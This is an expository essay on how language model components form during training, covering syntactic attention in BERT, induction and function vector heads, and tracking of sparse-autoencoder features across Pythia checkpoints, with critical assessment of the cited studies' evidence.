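The gain from brief suppression was small and temporary. Models trained under the penalty for only the first 3,000 steps were slightly ahead after 100,000 steps, and their parse score had jumped sooner and further, but by 300,000 steps there was no significant difference in quality. The team chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest loss of the durations they tried, which would tend to exaggerate a small advantage. The phrase "improves model quality" in the paper's abstract refers to faster learning rather than a better final model.

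Chen and colleagues attribute the gain to competition between two strategies. With syntactic attention suppressed, the loss began to fall sharply at around 6,000 steps, well before such attention normally forms. Predictions improved first where the model had a long context, and attention depended less on how near a word was. The models had apparently learned to use distant words with relevant meanings. A short suppression may let this strategy develop before syntactic attention takes over.

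Lifting the penalty in the middle of the shift to the other strategy produced the worst models. When it was lifted later, the parse score never jumped, although the team describes the lasting damage to the models' quality as limited.

### Whether the finished model uses the structure

Saphra sorts evidence by whether it comes from a finished model or from training, and by whether researchers observed, correlated or intervened. The findings on syntactic attention fill most of the resulting grid:

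| | Finished model | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Some heads in BERT link words to their grammatical parents (Clark and colleagues) | The parse score jumps, then the grammar score (Chen and colleagues) |
| Correlation | No significant link between parse score and grammar across 25 models (Chen and colleagues) | None reported |
| Intervention | Syntactic heads are among the last to go when translation models lose heads (Voita and colleagues) | Suppression lowers the grammar score, and promotion brings its jump forward (Chen and colleagues) |

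The training experiments are the strongest evidence that syntactic attention matters to grammar in BERT. Chen and colleagues conclude that BERT needs it to develop grammatical abilities. But when they suppressed it throughout training, the model also lacked it during testing, so a low grammar score could mean that BERT needs syntactic attention either to learn grammar or to apply grammar it learned some other way.

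To separate these possibilities, researchers could run the opposite experiment and remove syntactic attention only after it and the grammatical ability had developed normally. If the grammar score survived, the model would have needed syntactic attention only while learning grammar. If the score collapsed, the finished model would seem to depend on syntactic attention, unless the damage came from the kind of entanglement Saphra describes.

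"Necessary" also needs some qualification. The suppressed models still scored 62%, clearly above guessing, and Chen and colleagues say that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it had lost. The experiments show that this training recipe produces worse grammar without the structure, but they don't show that no BERT could learn grammar without it.

Another difficulty is that grammatically linked words are often neighbours. A head that always attends to the next word would link "ugly" to "nests" without any sensitivity to grammar, and the penalty would discourage that head too. The suppressed models did attend less to nearby words. The Gradient essay raises the similar problem that a model might connect "football" and "match" only because they often occur together.

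Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty may have affected something closely related to syntactic attention. They reply that it targets syntax directly, and that the grammar score always jumped after the parse score, even when they changed the timing of the parse score's jump. That makes coincidence unlikely, but the timing of changes in attention to neighbouring words would have shifted as well. A useful control would penalise attention between words that are the same distances apart but not syntactically related.

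In *How a model got its weights*, Trott describes a more direct test of whether a model relies on particular heads. He and a colleague looked for heads that help a language model work out which meaning of a word is intended by attending to clues, such as "marinated" in "marinated lamb". In a small model, some heads began attending to such clues just as the model became better at telling the meanings apart. To check that the heads were responsible, the pair ablated them at every checkpoint. Early in training this made no difference, because the model couldn't yet do the task. Later it hurt performance more than ablating random heads did.

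The same test on BERT's syntactic heads would show when the model starts to depend on them and whether it ever stops, but it wouldn't determine the right name for them. When Trott and his colleague varied the sentences, some heads in small models seemed to be merely attending to the previous word.

### What training may have reinforced

BERT's training record supports a historical claim of sorts, that gradient descent likely strengthened these heads partly because linking syntactically related words lowered the loss. Syntactic attention appeared just as the loss fell steeply. Promoting it improved predictions early on, and suppressing it made them worse in the long run.

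Gradient descent more likely first strengthened these heads because they helped predict words from the surrounding phrase than because they supported the grammatical ability that BLiMP measures. This kind of word prediction improved at the same time as the parse score, while the grammar score jumped later. BLiMP could have missed small early gains in grammar, but on this evidence the heads' original selected-effect function may differ from the ability they later supported. If so, the heads could be needed for grammar without having first been reinforced for it, and the suppression experiment bears mainly on whether they are needed.

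### Asking why a behaviour developed

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan et al., 2026), which Saphra co-authored, proposes this approach for the whole field. The title compares developers who train a model and then try to train out its faults to film crews who leave mistakes for the editors to correct. The paper argues that explaining why a model gave a particular output has limited scientific value, and that researchers should instead ask, "why did the model develop this behavior?"

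Biderman and colleagues propose three increasingly demanding signs of progress. Researchers should learn to predict a model's properties from its training setup, then to redirect training when it is going wrong, and finally to design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Researchers can already predict a model's loss fairly well from its size and the amount of computation used to train it, but they can't predict most of its abilities or biases.

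Why BERT developed grammatical ability is a separate question from how the trained model uses grammar. Someone planning to train another BERT could use Chen and colleagues' results to predict when grammatical ability will appear and what will happen if they suppress syntactic attention. Knowing the accuracy of one eighth-layer head in one trained model would help little with these predictions.

However, Biderman and colleagues also claim that interpretations of finished models can mislead unless evidence from training confirms them. They argue that individual neurons are often the wrong level of description, because the neurons involved change between training runs while the general mechanism stays the same. They treat Chen and colleagues' work as confirming a link between a mechanism and a behaviour. Their other main example is class-selective neurons. They repeat the summary that these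 neurons damage performance, although the experiments support a narrower claim.

Evidence from training runs can strengthen a general claim about BERT models, such as that syntactic attention usually supports grammar. But comparing many finished models can also show which findings are general, and the comparison of 25 models found no significant link between syntactic attention and grammar. Evidence from other training runs is indirect when the claim is about one particular model, because each run produces different weights.

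Barez and colleagues distinguish between studying training to explain how mechanisms form and using it to answer questions about the model itself. They caution that an explanation that holds at one checkpoint may fail at another from the same run, because different components can come to perform the same function. To find out whether a finished BERT relies on its direct-object head, researchers would still have to intervene on that head and measure the effect on the model's grammatical performance.

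Biderman and colleagues expect some readers to object that engineering works well enough without a theory of training, and that safety problems are too urgent to wait for one. They reply that they want to supplement current methods, not replace them, and that fixes made without understanding tend to fail in new situations. They also warn against mistaking a successful recipe for an explanation. Suppressing syntactic attention for 3,000 steps is such a recipe. It speeds up BERT's training for a while, but the explanation of why it works still relies on indirect evidence of a competing strategy.

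## Induction heads and learning from context

An induction head is an attention head that continues sequences from earlier in a text. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Dursley" a likelier next word. Researchers understand how these heads work much better than they understand the syntactic heads in BERT. The copying takes two heads in different layers. Suppose a model has read the tokens A B C A, where a token is a word or part of a word, and has to predict the next one:

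1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one before it and copies over which token that was. The position of B now carries the information that A came before it.
2. At the second A, the induction head's query q matches the key k at any position marked as coming after A, so the head attends to B.
3. The induction head copies B towards the output, which makes the model more likely to predict B.

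This works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training, so researchers can test for induction heads with random tokens. They show the model a random sequence twice. At each token x′_i in the second copy, they measure how much attention the head pays to the token that followed x_i in the first copy, and then take the average:

induction score = (1/n) Σ_i α(x′_i → x_{i+1})

A head counts as an induction head if it scores highly and also raises the probability of the token it attends to. The label therefore describes what the head does now, not how it developed, so a researcher could apply it without any checkpoints from earlier in training.

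### The claim about learning from context

In-context learning means getting better at predicting a text by using what came earlier in it, while the weights stay fixed. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. They included looser versions of the mechanism, which match tokens that are similar rather than identical. Their measure compares the loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text:

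in-context learning = L_50 − L_500

They studied 34 transformers and saved copies of each during training. In models with more than one layer, the measure rose abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times (e^0.4) the probability it gives the correct 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump.

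The models' predictions also changed as one would expect if they had begun to copy. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, they got better at completing later occurrences of "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

Models with one layer developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, as expected if the mechanism needs two layers. To test the connection, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the key of the token before it:

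new k_j = s · k_j + (1 − s) · k_{j−1}

One experiment blends each token's attention key with the previous token's key, in a proportion learned during training. The blend does the previous-token head's job, so even a one-layer model can form induction heads. One-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. This makes it very unlikely that induction heads and in-context learning appear at the same time by coincidence. But the change would also help any other mechanism that depends on combining neighbouring tokens, so it doesn't show that induction heads account for all in-context learning.

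The best evidence came from ablations in small attention-only models, where induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the time they formed until the end of training. The results were less clear for small models that also had layers of ordinary neurons, and the team had no ablations for its full-scale models. For those, it relied on the shared timing of induction heads and in-context learning, the resemblance to small models, and examples. In a 13-billion-parameter model, for instance, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to matching words across English, French and German.

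Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning in large models as medium and correlational. They thought the evidence was stronger for the point when the heads form than for the end of training, because a model's mechanisms could keep changing while the measure of in-context learning stayed constant.

### Heads that represent the task

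A model given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes heads that seem to help with such tasks. Researchers add up the outputs of these heads on prompts with examples to make a "function vector". Adding this vector to the model's activity on a prompt without examples often makes the model perform the task. In GPT-J, an open language model, some of these heads were induction heads, but others didn't pass the random-token test.

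Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Seven belonged to Pythia, a family of open models released with their checkpoints, and the others were four versions of GPT-2 and one of Llama 2. To find function vector heads, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much likelier the right answer became:

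function vector score = P(answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)

Induction heads and function vector heads were defined as the top 2% of heads on their respective scores. The two groups shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. But heads that ranked at the top on one score usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other. An experiment that removes induction heads can therefore also remove heads that help represent the task.

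Yin and Steinhardt ablated between 1% and 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. Most of that damage disappeared when they spared the top function vector heads, and in models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of heads mattered about equally.

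The results differed on L_50 − L_500, the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced it more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap shrank in larger models. Much of the apparent disagreement is therefore about what counts as in-context learning.

How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on the task. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on sequences of artificial tokens when researchers removed their induction heads, while removing other heads did little harm. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, distinguish heads that copy single tokens from heads that copy whole words or phrases. When they ablated the token-copying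 heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have repeated word for word. Models seem to need these heads for verbatim repetition, but that is a much narrower claim than saying they need induction heads to learn from context in general.

### Heads that change their function

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the strongest function vector heads began as induction heads, with induction scores as high as those of heads that stayed induction heads. Those scores then fell as their function vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed from a function vector head to an induction head, but some function vector heads had never had high induction scores.

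Suppose a researcher had labeled one of these heads a copying head at step 2,000 because training had strengthened it for copying. The label might well have been correct then. If early history permanently fixed a head's function, copying would still be this head's function at step 143,000, and the head would be failing to perform it. Someone who relied on the label would expect ablation to damage copying, but it would mainly damage the model's ability to work out a task from examples.

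The biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term "exaptation" in 1982 for a trait that is useful in a way it didn't originally evolve for. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they helped them fly. Gould and Vrba reserved the word "function" for what selection had shaped a trait to do, and called its other uses "effects". But once feathers helped with flight, selection could reshape them for flying, and those changes were adaptations. The converted heads resemble feathers at that later stage, since gradient descent kept changing their weights while their new role developed. It presumably did so because the new role lowered the loss, though nobody has measured this for individual heads.

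Converted heads may not have lost their original function. Yin and Steinhardt consider the possibility that a converted head performs both functions, and that its induction score falls only because its attention is now split between them. They think this is unlikely, because function vector heads without high induction scores still matter a great deal. That shows a head can perform the new function without induction, but not that the converted heads have stopped performing induction. Researchers could check by ablating the converted heads in the finished model and testing whether the model copies less well.

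The new function may also be a more general version of the old one. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, on abstract patterns such as ABA. Without examples, the model got 1% right, and adding a function vector raised this to 86%. The researchers then removed seven heads thought to perform "symbolic induction", which continues a pattern of roles regardless of which tokens fill them. Accuracy fell only to 65%, and didn't fall at all on the pattern ABB. The function vector apparently supplied much of what those heads normally contribute. If function vectors carry this kind of signal, a head that moved from copying tokens to representing tasks may still be continuing patterns, but more abstract ones.

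Some early induction heads change their behavior later in training. In the single-author preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked three models with about a billion active parameters. Of the heads that passed an induction test when the circuit formed or at the end of training, only about a third passed both times. Some of the heads that dropped out became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token of a text regardless of what it is, and ablating them no longer harmed induction. Others began to attend to earlier copies of the current token, and the model still needed them for induction. Both kinds had stopped looking like induction heads, so it took ablation to tell which ones induction still depended on.

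### Training without a reward for copying

Yin and Steinhardt suspect that models learn induction heads first, because they are simpler, and then build function vector heads from them. The order in which the two kinds of head appear is consistent with this, but it is also consistent with two mechanisms that develop independently at different speeds.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the connection between induction heads and learning from context in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text but excluded from the loss every token that completed a repeat of an earlier pair, which was 31.7% of the tokens. They call the method Hapax, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

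After 5,000 steps, an ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with only 13.3% for the Hapax model. The team also trained a control model, ignoring the same number of tokens at random, and it scored 93.5%. The Hapax model's poor copying therefore resulted from which tokens the team ignored, not how many.

At the end of training, the team tested the models on 34 tasks that require new answers, such as naming capitals or translating words. The Hapax model averaged 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some prompts contained the right answer in one of the examples, which favours a model that copies. When the team excluded those prompts, the Hapax model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The Hapax model learned the tasks at about the same time as the ordinary model. It also developed function vector heads, which still mattered to its performance.

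A model can learn to work out tasks from examples without suddenly forming strong induction heads. But the Hapax model still had some weak induction heads, so a little copying may help. The main comparison also uses only one training run of each kind.

### What induction heads need in order to form

Although induction heads appear abruptly, training may not discover the whole mechanism at once. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, found that several parts develop together. They trained a two-layer transformer to label pictures of handwritten characters. Each input contained two labelled characters and then a third to be labelled, which matched one of the first two. The labels changed at random between inputs, so the network had to use the examples. For a long time it guessed between the two labels in the input, and then its accuracy rose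 quickly from 50% to almost 100%.

Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they supplied perfect versions of some steps in the mechanism from the start of training and left the network to learn the rest. Supplying the previous-token step made the jump much quicker, but learning was still abrupt. It became smooth only when the network had only one of three parts left to learn: passing on the previous token, matching it to the current one, or copying the label to the output.

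A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Let a, b and c be the strengths of the three parts, and suppose that the network succeeds when their product is 1:

L = ½(1 − abc)²

∂L/∂a = −bc(1 − abc)

If a, b and c all start at 0.01, the gradient on a is about −0.0001. If b and c are clamped at 1, it is −0.99, nearly 10,000 times as large. Gradient descent therefore does little to strengthen a previous-token head for its part in induction until the other parts have begun to form. Until then, any strengthening must come mostly from other effects. In this network, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the output early in training and later stopped.

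The fully trained network was redundant enough that ablating single heads did not reveal which ones were useful. Removing any one of the eight heads in its second layer made almost no difference, and even removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about 1%. But that head alone could reach 98% accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, can predict when induction heads will form from two training settings. If each update uses B passages of C tokens, the number of updates needed is

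U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

With 16 passages of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated closely (r = 0.986), and model size made no significant difference. With longer passages, the heads formed after fewer updates. By contrast, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time needed in a minimal artificial task grows with the square of the context length. To explain a similar conflict with another study, Aoyama and colleagues suggest that longer passages make the right token harder to find, but in natural text they also contain more repetition and provide more tokens per update.

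Their experiments on the data come closer to showing what training reinforces. They trained 60 small models on artificial text and varied two quantities:

- Frequency: how often a token A that has already appeared, followed by B, appears again.
- Reliability: how often B then follows A again.

Induction heads formed when the frequency was 10% and the reliability 50%, but not when the frequency was 50% and the reliability 10%. In both cases, 5% of all tokens completed a repeated pair, but in the second case copying would have given the wrong answer nine times out of ten. Like Sober's toy, the comparison separates two properties that usually go together. It supports the historical claim that training strengthens induction heads because copying predicts the next token, which a test of a finished model couldn't have shown.

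Induction heads don't always form, even when they would be useful. When each token in the artificial text was independent of the one before it, they did not form by the main measure, even with frequency and reliability both at 90%. They are also less common when another component does the same job. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a separate component for copying. On a test with 128 tokens, these models copied better than ordinary models and had four induction heads instead of 13 to 15. This difference is what one would expect if components compete during training to remove the same errors.

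### Counting only recent selection

Training checkpoints showed when induction heads form, and that many function vector heads began as induction heads. Induction heads formed when in-context learning scores jumped, but this shared timing was a poor guide to what the heads do in a finished model, partly because of how researchers had measured in-context learning. When Şahin and colleagues calculated L_50 − L_500 only on tokens that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model's sudden jump disappeared and it did no better than the Hapax model, which showed that the jump had mostly measured copying. Ablation showed that small attention-only models depend on induction heads, and that larger models depend much more on function vector heads for tasks with examples. Testing whether induction heads had to form before function vector heads required changing how models were trained.

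A defender of historical functions could accept all this and reply that the problem comes only from looking too far back. Peter Godfrey-Smith's modern history theory, published in 1994, counts only the selection that has recently maintained a trait, as with the emu's wings. Feathers can then have the function of helping birds fly, whatever they first evolved for. A converted head would have the function of representing tasks if that is why training kept it in the later steps. This gives the right answer for the heads in Pythia, but someone has to decide which steps count as recent. The change took place over tens of thousands of steps, and a head might get different functions depending on whether one counts the last 1,000 steps or the last 100,000.

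The most natural choice is the very end of training, but then history has little left to add. Many training recipes shrink every weight slightly at each step, so that a weight lasts only if something keeps restoring it. In the simplest version, the update is

w_new = w_old − η(∂L/∂w + λw)

where λ sets how strongly weights shrink. A weight holds steady when ∂L/∂w = −λw. For a positive weight, the gradient is then negative, which means that making the weight smaller would raise the loss. The weight persists because of what it contributes, just as the modern history theory requires. But anyone with the final weights and the training data can calculate ∂L/∂w without a single earlier checkpoint. The theory avoids outdated labels by asking nearly the same question as an ablation on the training data.

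The two can still differ when the last stage of training is unusual. Developers often train a finished language model further on a narrower set of texts. If those texts contained almost no repeated sequences, and nothing else in them rewarded copying, recent training wouldn't have maintained the induction heads for copying. The heads would then have lost that function according to the modern history theory, even if they still continued every repeated sequence in a prompt.

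## Features tracked through the training of Pythia

Researchers who study induction heads know in advance what they are looking for. Training history would be more valuable if it could also lead them to important components that nobody had thought to look for. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) think it can, in *Features have life history. And we should care*. They followed thousands of features through the training of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, and picked out about 50 in each that lasted through most of it. Removing these features together damaged the models more than removing other groups of similar size.

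### Matching features between checkpoints

The team used seven checkpoints of each model: the random starting weights (step 0), steps 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000 and 120,000, and the finished model at step 143,000. At each checkpoint they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each of four layers. An autoencoder numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at one checkpoint has nothing to do with feature 500 at the next. To find out which features corresponded, the team recorded the activity a_u(s) of each feature u on the same 20,000 tokens s, and calculated how closely features from neighbouring checkpoints correlated:

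r(u, v) = Σ_s (a_u(s) − ā_u)(a_v(s) − ā_v) / (‖a_u − ā_u‖ · ‖a_v − ā_v‖)

An algorithm paired the features to maximize their total correlation, and the team accepted pairs with r of at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient, because at r = 0.5 one feature's activity accounts for only a quarter (r²) of the variation in the other's.

A feature's "life history" is a chain of such pairs. Stecher and colleagues call a feature a carrier if its chain covers at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 carriers, compared with 2,408 active features at the end of training, and Pythia-410M had 49, compared with 4,114. At step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 37 of the 51 and 29 of the 49 were already present.

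The definition partly guarantees this early start, since a feature must exist by step 40,000 to appear at four of the six checkpoints. When the team required all six, 37 carriers remained in the smaller model. All of them were necessarily present at step 1,000, because it is one of the six checkpoints, but the team treated this as a stronger sign of early formation.

The matching can also lose track of features that persist. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that autoencoders with different random starting points learn partly different features, and Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known failures. Suppose each new autoencoder has a 60% chance of recovering a given feature. A feature present throughout would then match across all five transitions from step 1,000 to the end with a probability of 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so most lasting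 features would look short-lived. When Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other random seeds, the number of carriers changed by at most 12%, but this doesn't measure how many lasting features the matching missed.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this problem by training one network, called a crosscoder, on 32 checkpoints at once. They also studied Pythia-160M, along with a version with 6.9 billion parameters. A crosscoder gives each feature i a single activity f_i(x) on token x, which all the checkpoints share, and a separate direction d_i^t for each checkpoint t. It approximates the model's activity at that checkpoint as

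a^t(x) ≈ Σ_i f_i(x) · d_i^t + b^t

where b^t is a constant. If a feature doesn't exist at some checkpoint, the crosscoder's training shrinks its direction there towards zero. The length of d_i^t therefore shows how strongly the feature is present.

Most features last when measured by this method. They begin to form mainly around step 1,000, and most are present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Eleven of those checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that formed at that step and survived to the end would be present in only 66%. This persistence seems to conflict with Stecher and colleagues' finding that carriers are rare.

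Separate autoencoders can break up a feature that persisted. A crosscoder's shared activity makes it easy to count a slowly changing feature as one, but Ge and colleagues found that their crosscoder also sometimes splits a concept over time. Three of its features responded to long repeated passages, each during a different period of training. Such splitting mostly affected features that fire often, as carriers tend to, so a crosscoder might record one carrier as several short-lived features. Running both methods on the same layer of Pythia-160M would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tracking method.

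### The cost of removing the carriers

To test whether the carriers matter, Stecher and colleagues removed all of them at once, across the four layers, and measured how much the loss rose. As the baseline, they used the model running on the autoencoders' approximations of its activity, so that errors in those approximations wouldn't count towards the rise. Loss is measured in nats, and a rise of 0.90 nats means the correct next token typically gets e^−0.90, or 41%, of its previous probability.

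For comparison, the team removed two other groups of about the same size. They had arranged the features in a hierarchy, with a broad feature above a narrower one if it fires on most of the same tokens. Roots have at least ten features below them, and leaves have none. One comparison group contained short-lived roots from the same layers as the carriers, and the other contained leaves matched by layer and firing rate.

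| Features removed | Cost in Pythia-160M, in nats (95% interval) | Cost in Pythia-410M, in nats (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Short-lived roots | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the smaller model, the intervals for carriers and short-lived roots overlap a good deal, though overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference. The difference is 0.33 nats, with an interval of roughly −0.16 to 0.82 if we treat the two measurements as independent, so it could be due to chance. Comparing the two measurements passage by passage might give a clearer answer.

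Stecher and colleagues say that carriers cost about 91 times as much as leaves. This ratio is nearly meaningless because it divides the carriers' cost, 0.90, by a cost for leaves that is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the leaves' true cost were 0.12, the top of its interval, the ratio would be 7.5. In the larger model, the ratio is 2.2.

The evidence that carriers matter more than short-lived roots is much stronger in the larger model. Removing carriers harms performance almost four times as much, and the intervals are far apart. However, removing leaves also does more harm than removing short-lived roots, although the team had included leaves as a baseline that should have almost no effect. A feature's place in the hierarchy is evidently a poor guide to its importance in this model.

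The team matched the short-lived roots to the carriers by layer, level in the hierarchy and number, but apparently not by firing rate. If carriers fire more often, that difference, rather than their history, could explain some of the gap. It's also unclear what "removing" features means, because the paper describes it once as setting them to zero and once as replacing them with their average. The choice could matter a lot for features that are active much of the time.

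### Readable labels and causal weight

In an experiment reported in an appendix, Stecher and colleagues gave a language model the eight tokens that most strongly activated each carrier in Pythia-160M, along with the kind of token the carrier made likelier, and asked it for a short label and a confidence rating. The model labelled 32 of the 51 carriers with high or medium confidence. One of these fires on words that open a sentence and qualify what follows, such as "Although" and "Despite", and others fire on legal boilerplate or word endings. Many of the other 19 fire on broken text, such as fragments of Chinese, Japanese and Korean or the symbol that stands in for an unreadable character.

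Removing the 32 carriers with confident labels raised the loss by 0.001 nats (−0.31 to 0.17), while removing the 19 with poor labels raised it by 0.91 (0.06 to 2.55), about as much as removing all 51. Stecher and colleagues say their finding holds even without the debris features, but it's hard to see how, since removing the other carriers didn't measurably raise the loss.

So a confidently assigned label did not show that the model depended on the feature. The label "sentence-opening connectives" may accurately describe when a feature fires even if the model predicts text just as well without that feature.

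A poorly labelled feature can still be easy to understand. A second language model labelled 20 of the carriers without seeing the first model's answers, and the two agreed on the concept in 18 cases but agreed less about confidence. For a carrier whose top eight tokens were all the replacement symbol, the first model wrote "noise" with low confidence, and the second wrote "encoding-error characters" with high confidence. The second label is readable, so part of the divide may be between features that people find interesting and features that they don't. A researcher who skipped the dull ones would have missed most of the damage.

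The effect of removing the debris features on the loss is also very uncertain. The team calculated the intervals by resampling 32 passages of text, so an interval this wide means the effect varied greatly between passages, perhaps because a few contained a lot of garbled text. Measuring the loss separately for ordinary English words would show whether the debris features also help the model predict normal text.

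An increase in loss of 0.001 also doesn't prove that the readable carriers do nothing. The loss is averaged over all tokens, so the increase could be small even if a few tokens were strongly affected, just as average accuracy didn't reveal the waterfall neuron's effect on waterfalls. Other features might also supply the same information when these are missing. But all 51 carriers had lasted through most of training, and 32 of them turned out to be dispensable by the team's own measure. The team needed an ablation to tell which carriers the model depended on, because knowing how long a feature had lasted wasn't enough.

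### What an early start explains

Stecher and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict which features would become carriers, using measurements at step 1,000. Its AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen future carrier above a randomly chosen other feature 80% of the time.

Carriers are rare, which limits the classifier's usefulness. At step 1,000 the smaller model had 3,198 active features, of which 37 were future carriers. Of the 37 features that the classifier ranked highest, only four were carriers and 33 were false alarms, though this is still nine times better than chance. Most of the predictive power came from how broadly a feature fired. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 survived to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter.

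The paper sums up this result as "function precedes direction", where "function" means the pattern of tokens on which a feature fires. This pattern is neither a selected-effect function, which would explain why training kept the feature, nor a causal role, which would describe what the feature contributes. Stecher and colleagues cite Nicholas Shea for their usage, but it differs from his notion of a task function.

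A feature's contribution depends on its direction, because later layers respond to the direction in which it changes the model's activity. The carriers' directions kept changing long after step 1,000. When the team reset the carriers in the fully trained models to their directions from that step, the loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they removed the carriers. The carriers may still have had the same function early on, since the layers that use them were changing too. Ge and colleagues found that most features turn sharply around step 1,000, ending almost at right angles to their earlier directions. Old directions might therefore be useless for any feature, and the team could check this by making the same swap for short-lived roots.

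Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tracked what features contribute at different stages. They trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from three models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. For each feature they estimated the indirect effect (IE), meaning how much removing the feature would weaken the model's preference for the correct form of a verb. They then compared the effects at two checkpoints:

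relative indirect effect = |IE_2| / (|IE_1| + |IE_2|)

A value near 0 means the feature matters only at the earlier checkpoint, and a value near 1 means it matters only at the later one.

After 1 billion tokens of training, Pythia relied on detectors for particular strings, such as the ending "-ans" or the word "woman". By the end of training, it relied more on general grammatical features, such as detectors for plural nouns and prepositions. Accuracy had already levelled off by 4 billion tokens, roughly step 2,000. Many features were important both at that checkpoint and in the finished model, but others mattered at only one of the two. A detector for "man" mattered after 1 billion tokens and again at the end, but hardly at all after 4 billion.

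These results fit poorly with Stecher and colleagues' suggestion that the first 1% of training largely settles which features matter and the rest adjusts their directions. The conflict is indirect, because Bayazit and colleagues measured one grammatical skill in a larger model, whereas Stecher and colleagues measured the loss on all text. A feature's presence at a checkpoint doesn't show that the model uses it there. Bayazit and colleagues tested for use by ablating the most important features one at a time. In Pythia, the relative indirect effect predicted which checkpoint the ablation would harm more, with an average correlation of 0.95. The correlation was 0.79 for a similar ratio based on how strongly the feature was present, and only 0.32 for one task at the earliest pair of checkpoints.

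Stecher and colleagues also claim that the carriers "seed" later features. In the smaller model, the share of active features that sit somewhere below a carrier in the hierarchy grew from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end of training. But much of this growth came from a fall in the total number of active features. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the share rose from 45% to 62%, while the number of features below carriers rose by only 19. The total fell by 820, mainly because almost all the active features in one layer disappeared.

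About a third of the carriers in each model were already weakly active at step 0, before any training. Training can't have produced these, but it may have kept them. If it kept them because of something they did, that would be enough to give them a selected-effect function. Stecher and colleagues hypothesize that broad features survive because they fire in more contexts and so receive more of the gradient signal, but they describe their evidence as correlational.

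Some of these features may have a simpler explanation. The replacement symbol is the same distinctive input at every checkpoint, and even a network with random weights will respond to it differently from other tokens. A feature that fires on it could therefore last throughout training without being selected for. Ge and colleagues also found many features at step 0, but most of theirs gradually faded.

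Seven checkpoints show that a feature lasted, but not which of its effects made it last. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) points out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. They could get better evidence by measuring how a carrier's firing affected the loss while training was strengthening the carrier, or by suppressing the carrier at step 1,000 and observing how the rest of training proceeds without it.

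### History as a guide to where to look

The harm from removing the carriers depends only on the finished model's weights, regardless of how training produced them. A critic can therefore say that Stecher and colleagues used the checkpoints only to identify candidates, and that they learned about the carriers' importance entirely from ablation.

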